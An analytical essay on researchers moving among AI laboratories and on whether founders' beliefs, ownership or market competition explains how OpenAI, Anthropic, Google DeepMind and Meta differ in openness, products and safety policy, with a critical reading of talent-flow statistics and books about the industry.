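Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its treatment of safety and went on to do similar research at Anthropic. A move like that could make two laboratories more alike, because the newcomer knows how the old one trains and tests its models. It could also make them less alike, because OpenAI lost someone who argued for caution and Anthropic, which already had many such people, gained another.

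Some people expect laboratories to grow alike because researchers spread the methods and habits they learned in their last job. If so, a laboratory should come to resemble the places it recruits from, and the changes should follow the hiring. Others expect laboratories to grow apart because researchers sort themselves by belief. In that case, researchers who move should already agree with the laboratory they join, most moves between two laboratories that disagree should be in one direction, and both laboratories should end up with fewer dissenters. Some of the difference between laboratories would then be a selection effect, caused by who joins and stays rather than by anything a laboratory does to its staff.

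Researchers who change laboratories may spread some parts of their culture and already share others with the laboratory they join. For example, a researcher can bring a new training method to a company whose fears about AI she already shared.

### From Google Brain to OpenAI to Anthropic

Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 prominent people across roughly 40 organisations, and traced many of them back to Google Brain. Ilya Sutskever left Brain for OpenAI. Dario Amodei did the same in July 2016, after nine months at Brain. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of models, made the same move after three years.

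Between December 2020 and February 2021, the Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Olah went with them, along with Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. By his account, the founders sorted themselves by belief, but they also took OpenAI's approach to building models with them. Both companies went on to use the scaling laws to plan larger models.

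The departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 were less coordinated. Fortune reported that by August, about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left earlier that year, told the magazine that people were "individually giving up".

Not all the researchers who left OpenAI joined Anthropic or stayed there. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He added that OpenAI had supported alignment work. Six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety work, left OpenAI in November and also joined Thinking Machines Lab.

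Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October to work on policy outside the industry. Fortune (2024) reported two of his reasons: OpenAI had placed tighter limits on what he could publish, and people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from a company that sold it.

Safety leaders can also change jobs without leaving the company. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's team responsible for catastrophic risks, had become an intern on a health care team there. He said he had missed writing code. OpenAI's safety work had lost its second leader in under a year, but a count of departures would omit him.

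### Meta's offers and the return from Thinking Machines

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff Meta's new superintelligence division. Amodei refused to match the offers, which reportedly reached $300 million. He said doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop.

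Meta hired so many people from its competitors that it is a natural test of whether researchers bring their culture with them. It did come to resemble its rivals. Shengjia Zhao, previously of OpenAI, became chief scientist of its new division, which kept the weights of its first model private. But within weeks of starting the recruitment drive, long before the newcomers had built anything, Zuckerberg had warned that Meta would publish fewer weights. He seems to have wanted a different kind of laboratory and hired people who already knew how to run one. If so, the change of culture led to the hiring, and the newcomers were less responsible for that change than the timing suggests.

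Laboratories could attract people with money more easily than they could keep them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) recounts that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. New laboratories could offer founders shares that might one day be worth billions, but Fortune (2026) noted that they could not afford to pay many employees as much cash as the established companies did.

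In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines together and returned to OpenAI. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) says the departure seemed acrimonious. All three had worked on GPT-4o at OpenAI, so they took their knowledge of that model to the start-up and brought back whatever they learned there. Fletcher and Khan can only guess why they returned.

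### Reasons given in 2026

Several of the best-known people in AI changed employer between May and August 2026.

| Person | Announced | From | To | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI | 19 May | Independent teaching | Anthropic | To return to research in "especially formative" years |
| Noam Shazeer, co-leader of Gemini | 18 June | Google | OpenAI | Excitement about the new team |
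| John Jumper, leader of AlphaFold | 19 June | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | No reason reported |
| Lilian Weng | Late July | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, reportedly | Health, and a wish for a more focused job |
| Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | 5 August | Google | Discovery Loop | More room for decisions that do not put profit first |

Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy would help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Weng's new job was also to work on AI that improves AI, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore recruiting for the same kind of project within about ten weeks of each other.

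The other statements are polite but not very informative. Shazeer called his decision difficult and said he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google (Quartz, 2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and his colleagues back (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). Jumper announced that he was leaving after nearly nine years (Singh, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, 2026) and called Google DeepMind a "special place".

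Dean came closest to criticising how his old employer made decisions. He told The New York Times that a team outside a public company can make choices that aren't in the company's purest financial interest, Nolan reports. His new company is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It remains tied to Alphabet, a founding investor that will supply its computing power. Google said that his departure was unrelated to Hassabis's change of role, which it announced the same day (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)).

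None of the five gave safety as a reason. This is only weak evidence against sorting by belief, because people who leave a company may still hold shares in it and so have reason to be gracious. Weng's case is harder to reconcile with sorting by belief. She had led safety at OpenAI, left during the 2024 exodus, and was reportedly returning less than two years later to work on self-improving AI.

### What the figures on movement can show

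The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own software. It found that engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic eight times as often as they moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and from DeepMind to Anthropic nearly eleven times as often as the reverse. It also reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

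Fortune (2025) and others reported the ratios as if each engineer at OpenAI were eight times more likely to move. But they appear to be ratios of headcounts, which depend on size. Suppose laboratory A has 4,000 staff and laboratory B has 1,000, and that in one year 2% of each leave for the other. Then 80 people go from A to B and 20 go from B to A. The ratio is four to one even though nobody prefers either laboratory. In general:

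ratio of moves = ratio of staff numbers × ratio of individual likelihoods

If DeepMind had four times Anthropic's staff, a ratio of eleven to one would mean that a DeepMind engineer was 2.75 times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to DeepMind. With six times the staff, the figure falls to about 1.8. Either figure still shows a preference for Anthropic, but a much smaller one than the headlines implied. SignalFire accepted part of this point, saying that some movement from DeepMind's "larger, tenured team" to a fashionable start-up was to be expected, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

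The retention figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees. Four more departures would have erased its lead over DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger, but in the two years after those hires, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman and much of the company's safety staff left.

SignalFire (2026) published no new ratios between laboratories, but Zeki Data, a British company, has newer ones. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic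 22.

Growth affects these ratios as much as company size affects SignalFire's, because a growing company has to hire more people than it loses. Zeki put annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. If each lost 10% of its staff a year, arrivals would outnumber departures by about 16 to 1 at Anthropic, 11 to 1 at OpenAI and 4 to 1 at DeepMind, even though staff at all three were equally likely to leave.

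Anthropic did better than this and OpenAI did worse. To match Zeki's ratios, Anthropic would have to lose about 7% of its staff a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover one year. Many of Anthropic's staff are also very new, and people seldom leave a job before their first shares vest. Even so, the figures suggest that Anthropic keeps its staff better than OpenAI does.

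Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. It is harder to tell why they left. Meta attracted almost as many as Anthropic, despite its much lower grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index. Those worried about safety may have gone to Anthropic and the unworried to Meta. But DeepMind staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

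Some of DeepMind's losses look like sorting by the kind of work people wanted to do, rather than by their concern about danger. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," one former engineer told Nolan, but suddenly Google wanted products from them. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that more research-minded staff were leaving to start companies. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. If people like him keep leaving, DeepMind will become more focused on products even without further orders from Google. In the same data, however, DeepMind was gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science while losing them in language models, so scientists in general were not abandoning it.

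### Contracts, shares and silence

Google DeepMind has made it hard for some researchers in Britain to join a competitor quickly. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described restrictions lasting months, and up to a year for some senior staff. The company pays them during this garden leave, but they cannot work for anyone else. A former employee asked who would want to hire someone who could not start for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who was by then at Microsoft and looking to hire DeepMind researchers, said that employees wrote to him every week in despair, and urged them not to sign these contracts. Google replied that its terms were standard and that it used them selectively.

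British courts will enforce non-compete clauses they consider reasonable. California does not enforce them, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Some DeepMind staff in Britain therefore considered moving to California before changing employers. This difference probably helps ideas spread faster among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Californian teams than between London and anywhere else.

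Garden leave, which delays a researcher's start at a new laboratory, protects secrets better than it keeps cultures separate. A year's delay makes her knowledge of her old laboratory's current model less useful, because other laboratories may have overtaken that model by the time she starts. The delay has much less effect on her habits, such as how she chooses a project or how readily she tells a manager that a launch should wait.

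Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. The suit suggests that Apple believes employees take knowledge with them when they change companies.

Unvested shares encourage employees to delay leaving, though Coxon gave his up when he left Anthropic. OpenAI once went further and tied departing employees' vested shares, which they had already earned, to a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024 and eventually kept his shares. OpenAI dropped the terms that May, after they became public. Such agreements still let people change jobs, but they remove evidence about why, because an employee who left out of disgust and signed might sound much like one who left for a raise.

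### Leaving the leading laboratories altogether

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A Chinese essay on Huxiu summarises them. Some of the eight feared losing control of the technology, and others objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, thought that people arguing about present-day bias or eventual extinction had neglected the job losses in between, and she wanted the transition to be gentler.

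Most had known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they stopped believing that they could change a laboratory from inside. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening carefully to everybody, agreeing, and then doing nothing. He described how a company's leaders tell themselves that it must first gather power and credibility, which they will use for good later. The company gathers them by building the technology it considers dangerous, and its leaders can keep postponing the good use as long as a competitor keeps going.

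Besides any loss of pay, people who left gave up computing power, colleagues, and early knowledge of what the next model could do. One researcher told Kokotajlo that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. Coxon said that staying had been a way of coping with powerlessness, because watching the next model train made him feel a little safer.

These eight people are not representative of everyone who leaves, since someone who went to Meta for higher pay would have been unlikely to give an interview about conscience. But their interviews show how sorting can happen even when no one joins a competitor. If critics decide that arguing is useless and leave, the remaining staff will agree with one another more, and the next critic will have fewer allies.

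Some researchers who leave the laboratories still influence them. Brundage founded AVERI, which aims to audit companies' safety work so that the companies don't assess it themselves. An auditor who works with several companies could spread common habits more widely than an employee who moves between two.

### Methods spread more easily than beliefs

The evidence that researchers spread their culture when they move is strongest for techniques. The people who developed the scaling laws at OpenAI took them to Anthropic, and researchers now work on self-improving AI at both companies. But laboratories also copy each other without exchanging staff. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while safety researchers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic and not the other way. Practices can also spread through papers, products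 and public pressure.

xAI is a hard case for anyone who thinks that newcomers bring their old culture with them. Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI before co-founding it. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, and went back a year later. Fletcher and Khan nevertheless found no sign in Grok's development of the systematic safety research they associate with those laboratories. The founders could build a strong model, but Musk decided how much testing it got.

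Sorting explains attitudes to risk better, at least up to 2024. Fletcher and Khan conclude that safety-minded researchers consistently left OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while more commercially minded people stayed or returned. Brandom reported that researchers were still moving to Anthropic in January 2026, when Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead, left OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan's conclusion is a little too simple, given the paths that Schulman and Weng took, and 60 prominent people may not resemble the thousands who work for them. Sorting also hasn't gone very far, since senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta signed the July 2026 petition alongside their counterparts at Anthropic.

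Selection for belief in a laboratory's mission is probably getting weaker. Anthropic could select for it when it hired a few dozen people a year, but a company that more than doubles its research staff annually has to take many who simply want to work on the best models or own the shares. SignalFire's 2026 report found that the leading laboratories' organisation charts were becoming more like those of large technology companies, with sizeable sales, legal and finance departments. Commercial growth explains this similarity better than the influence of researchers who changed laboratories.

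The most direct comparison comes from Jeff Wu, one of the eight in New York Magazine. He spent six years at OpenAI, partly on the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. He recalled that people at OpenAI stressed the enormous benefits of AI and had reason to play down the most extreme risks, while people at Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that their competitors were evil. Both companies kept building more powerful models, but their staff gave him nearly opposite reasons for doing so.

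## Founders, ownership or competition: what explains the differences

Wu found that people at OpenAI and Anthropic build similar models for nearly opposite reasons, so their beliefs may affect a laboratory less than its owners or competitors do. Some histories of the field start from what the founders believed and others from who paid for the research, while business analysts mostly ask whether a company is ahead of or behind its rivals.

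These explanations lead to different predictions. If founders' beliefs matter most, a laboratory should keep its habits for as long as the founders run it, even when the habits cost money. If ownership matters most, its habits should change when its funding changes. If competition matters most, laboratories with different founders and owners should start to act alike once they compete for the same customers.

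### Founders' beliefs

Cade Metz, a technology reporter, tells the broadest story of this kind in *Genius Makers* (2021), which draws on interviews with more than 400 people over about eight years. He follows a small group of scientists who kept working on neural networks after most of their colleagues had given up on the approach. They then took their ambitions and quarrels into the companies that hired them. In December 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, auctioned their tiny company from a hotel at Lake Tahoe. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work at Google.

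Hinton was clearly willing to give up some money for his preference. But Metz finished his book before ChatGPT was released, so he describes a period when the companies had few AI products to sell and scientists had unusual freedom.

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal conducted more than 250 interviews for her biography of Altman, according to InCom-UAB's *The Optimist*, and Altman cooperated with her. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* describes the book as close to an authorised biography, but not a hagiography. For example, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's board a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

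In Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, OpenAI owes a great deal to Altman's talent for persuading people and raising money. A reviewer quoted on the publisher W. W. Norton's page for the book writes that Altman turned Musk's "paranoia" into enormous sums for OpenAI while slowly making the organisation his own. Altman had previously run Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups and tells them to launch early and learn from their users. That advice may have shaped OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, though releasing products early also suited a company that needed revenue.

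Sebastian Mallaby talked to Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, an announcement by Mallaby's employer, the Council on Foreign Relations. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, describes Hassabis's aims in almost religious terms, but the company's origins were more practical. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) traces DeepMind's mission and its form, a start-up with the aims of a research institute, to Hassabis's earlier career. His first company, Elixir Studios, failed because it planned games that the computers of the time could not run. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience and found that he liked scientific goals but not the slow pace of academic laboratories.

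Mallaby's book also contains much of the case for ownership as the explanation. Hassabis could not find enough money in London, so he turned to Peter Thiel's investment fund in California and later sold the company to Google. Digitopoly's review of the book finds it "difficult to imagine an alternative path". If that is right, Hassabis's beliefs explain what DeepMind set out to do, but not who could later overrule him. The review also faults Mallaby for saying little about how discoveries reached Google's services, where a scientific mission and a commercial one were most likely to clash.

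### Ownership and the need for money

Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows Hassabis and Altman, who both wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit and tried to protect that aim with unusual legal structures. They then needed so much computing power that Hassabis came to depend on Google and Altman on Microsoft. Olson's best evidence is DeepMind's failed bid for independence, which she first reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but the board met only once, and Google eventually ended talks about a new legal structure for DeepMind.

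Google's refusal to let DeepMind become independent is good evidence of an owner's power, because the founders still wanted independence. It is weaker evidence of how owners affect daily research, since DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 during the same years.

Karen Hao wrote *Empire of AI* (2025) without OpenAI's help. She interviewed more than 260 people employed by or close to the company, according to Big Think. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that more than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and that the company withdrew an invitation to interview employees at its headquarters. Shortly before the book was published, Altman recommended the two other books about him and OpenAI, both of which he had taken part in.

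Hao mainly argues that OpenAI organised itself around scale, meaning more data, more chips and larger models, and used its mission to justify the burdens it placed on other people. Staff liked to say that the secret of how their systems worked, the word "scale", would fit on a grain of rice. A laboratory that believes this needs capital above all. In 2019 OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It also stopped publishing many of its methods and turned away from peer review, which its leaders explained as a safety measure.

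Some of Hao's reporting fits the first explanation better. She told Big Think that the delayed release of GPT-2 was the first clash between two camps at OpenAI. One camp feared catastrophe and wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, while the other thought AI would make everyone better off and saw no reason to hold the model back. *Empire of AI* says that Anthropic's founders disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the risk of AI devastating civilisation, though his secrecy about the Microsoft deal made things worse. Hao assumed that talk of utopia and extinction was only rhetoric until she met people whose voices trembled as they described how AI could kill their families.

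Her book was also the subject of the best-known dispute over accuracy, although it concerned water and not OpenAI's culture. Hao had written that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole local population. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the figure (WIRED, 2025). Hao (2025) then found that a Chilean government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figure was in cubic metres, which made her comparison a thousand times too high.

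Hao's corrected text says that the centre could use more water than the town's 88,000 or so residents, at 5.33 billion litres a year against their 5.10 billion, a ratio of 1.05. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao uses the most that Google would be allowed to draw, while Masley's figure implies that the centre would normally draw about a fifth of that. The mistake she corrected is a good reason to check the other numbers in the book, but it casts little doubt on what dozens of OpenAI employees told her about their workplace.

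Access probably influenced the authors' explanations. Hagey and Mallaby each spent a lot of time with a founder and centred the story on that founder. Hao, whom OpenAI shut out, focused on money and power. Founders tend to attribute a decision to conviction, while someone who argued against it and lost may attribute it to the funders. I would therefore trust these books more on what happened than on why.

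### Position in the market

The case for competition can be made without access to founders, because it assumes that their beliefs hardly matter. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and entrepreneur, argued in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that a company gains when the things its customers need alongside its own product become cheaper. Free AI models therefore benefit a business that sells advertising or cloud computing, but not one that sells access to models.

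*We Have No Moat*, a Google engineer's memo that leaked in May 2023, argued that Meta had gained the most from the leak of its first Llama model because volunteers were now improving it for free. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) was more critical, arguing that large companies can use openness to set technical standards and draw developers to their own platforms, which may make those companies more powerful.

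People often reduce these differences to a rule that labs in the lead keep their work closed while labs that are behind release theirs. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits the rule quite well. Less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, the company published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, but kept its best models closed.

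The revenue a company would lose by publishing is a better guide to how open it will be than whether it is ahead of its competitors. Google was ahead in 2017 and still published the transformer, but it had no language model to sell at the time. Meta was behind when it began to keep its weights private, and it was about to start selling a language model.

### Two scholarly accounts

Fletcher and Khan start with a successful product and work backwards through the decisions that made it possible. For OpenAI, they single out the choice in 2020 to sell access to GPT-3 instead of releasing its weights, which made the model an asset to protect. For Google, the crucial decision came in 2021, when managers held back LaMDA, a conversational model, because of worries about safety and reputation. For Anthropic, it was Amazon's investment of up to $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, which tied the company to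 a cloud provider much as OpenAI was tied to Microsoft.

These were managers' decisions about money and release, not scientific breakthroughs, which favours ownership and competition as explanations. But a history that starts from successful products leaves out companies that made the same choices and failed, and it cannot show what would have followed from a different choice. Fletcher and Khan suggest that Anthropic would probably not exist if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, but by their own dates its founders had set it up by February of that year. They also hypothesise that laboratories' habits converge because the same few people move among them, but they do not test this.

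In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study the beliefs of people who work on AI safety, without concentrating on founders. They treat these people as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four places where the group forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, learn from the forums which dangers to take seriously, and then get a job at a company that builds language models.

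This helps explain why employees of rival companies often have the same fears, and why Anthropic's early staff agreed about so much. It can't explain why two laboratories that both employ members of the community behave differently. A study of forums and prizes also doesn't show whether those members changed any decisions once they worked at a company.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers, by building an intellectual world outside universities, escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim, although nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers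 alone and did not compare them with other AI papers, so alignment research may be no worse than the rest of the field.

### The laboratories in 2020 and late 2026

One test of these explanations is whether the laboratories have become more alike. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not exist in 2020, so for that year the table covers only OpenAI and the laboratories of Google and Facebook. It compares them with their counterparts today, plus Anthropic.

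| | 2020 | Late 2026 | More alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI: a non-profit controlling a company with capped profits. DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory: parts of advertising companies | OpenAI and Anthropic: public benefit corporations, one under a foundation and one with a trust. The others: still parts of advertising companies | In their need for capital, but not in who has control |
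| Openness | Google and Facebook: most research and many model weights. OpenAI: GPT-3's design, but not its weights | All four: training methods and the weights of the best models kept private | Yes |
| Products | OpenAI: paid access to GPT-3 for selected developers. The others: mostly features inside their owners' products | All four: chat assistants, coding tools and paid access to models | Yes, very much |
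| Safety policy | Broad principles, such as OpenAI's charter | A safety framework at each company. Embedded outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | On paper |

OpenAI and Google were both less open in 2020 than people now tend to remember. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports that Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for a magazine article and found that the company's private conduct did not match its public claims. That December, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

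**Products and openness.** Google provides the clearest test, because its owner and most of its leaders were the same in early 2023 as in 2021. In 2021, it kept LaMDA from the public. About ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on the same technology as LaMDA, in such a hurry that the promotional video contained a factual error. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google changed course because a competitor's chatbot threatened its search business, not because its researchers had stopped worrying about chatbots.

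Google's restrictions on research papers followed the same threat, so competition explains most of the convergence on products and much of the convergence on secrecy. It doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to close GPT-3 in 2020, when nobody else sold anything similar. The better explanation is that OpenAI needed revenue and had to justify Microsoft's investment.

**Ownership.** Olson and Hao seem right that the cost of chips has pushed independent laboratories towards the same few sources of money, first cloud companies and then the stock market. But the laboratories still differ in who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic has a trust through which outsiders with no financial stake choose most of the board. Investors seldom ask for such an arrangement, so it is hard to explain without the founders' beliefs. OpenAI's foundation is weaker evidence that founders' beliefs matter, because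 the company kept it in control only after state attorneys general became involved.

Anthropic and OpenAI differed more sharply in February 2026, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of Claude or be labelled a supply-chain risk, which would also have stopped government contractors from working with the company. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI accepted a deal with the same department. Both companies sold similar models and needed the revenue, so neither ownership nor competition explains the difference very well. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and Fletcher and Khan do not rule out that Anthropic was positioning itself commercially or trying to negotiate. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that response from customers, and the business it stood to lose by refusing was clear beforehand.

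DeepSeek's release of open weights is the other clear case where a founder's beliefs explain a difference between labs, though Liang's own money mattered too. A founder with the same convictions but less money might have had to give them up.

None of the three explanations fully accounts for the laboratories' safety policies. In 2020, no laboratory had a framework linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic published the first, and by August 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one. Anthropic's founders influenced the form of these documents, but governments did much to spread them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so.

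The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in one field grow alike because governments press them to, because they copy one another when they are unsure what works, and because their staff share a profession. All three have happened in AI. One company invented a framework that others could copy and lawmakers could require, and many of the people who wrote these policies belong to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

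The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds to the pressure. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

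The accord, which does not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, will make the American companies look more alike. Its first requirement will change little at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already have safety teams. SpaceX will have to change more, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. SpaceX could still appear to keep its promise if it set up a team by the deadline but gave it no power to delay a launch.
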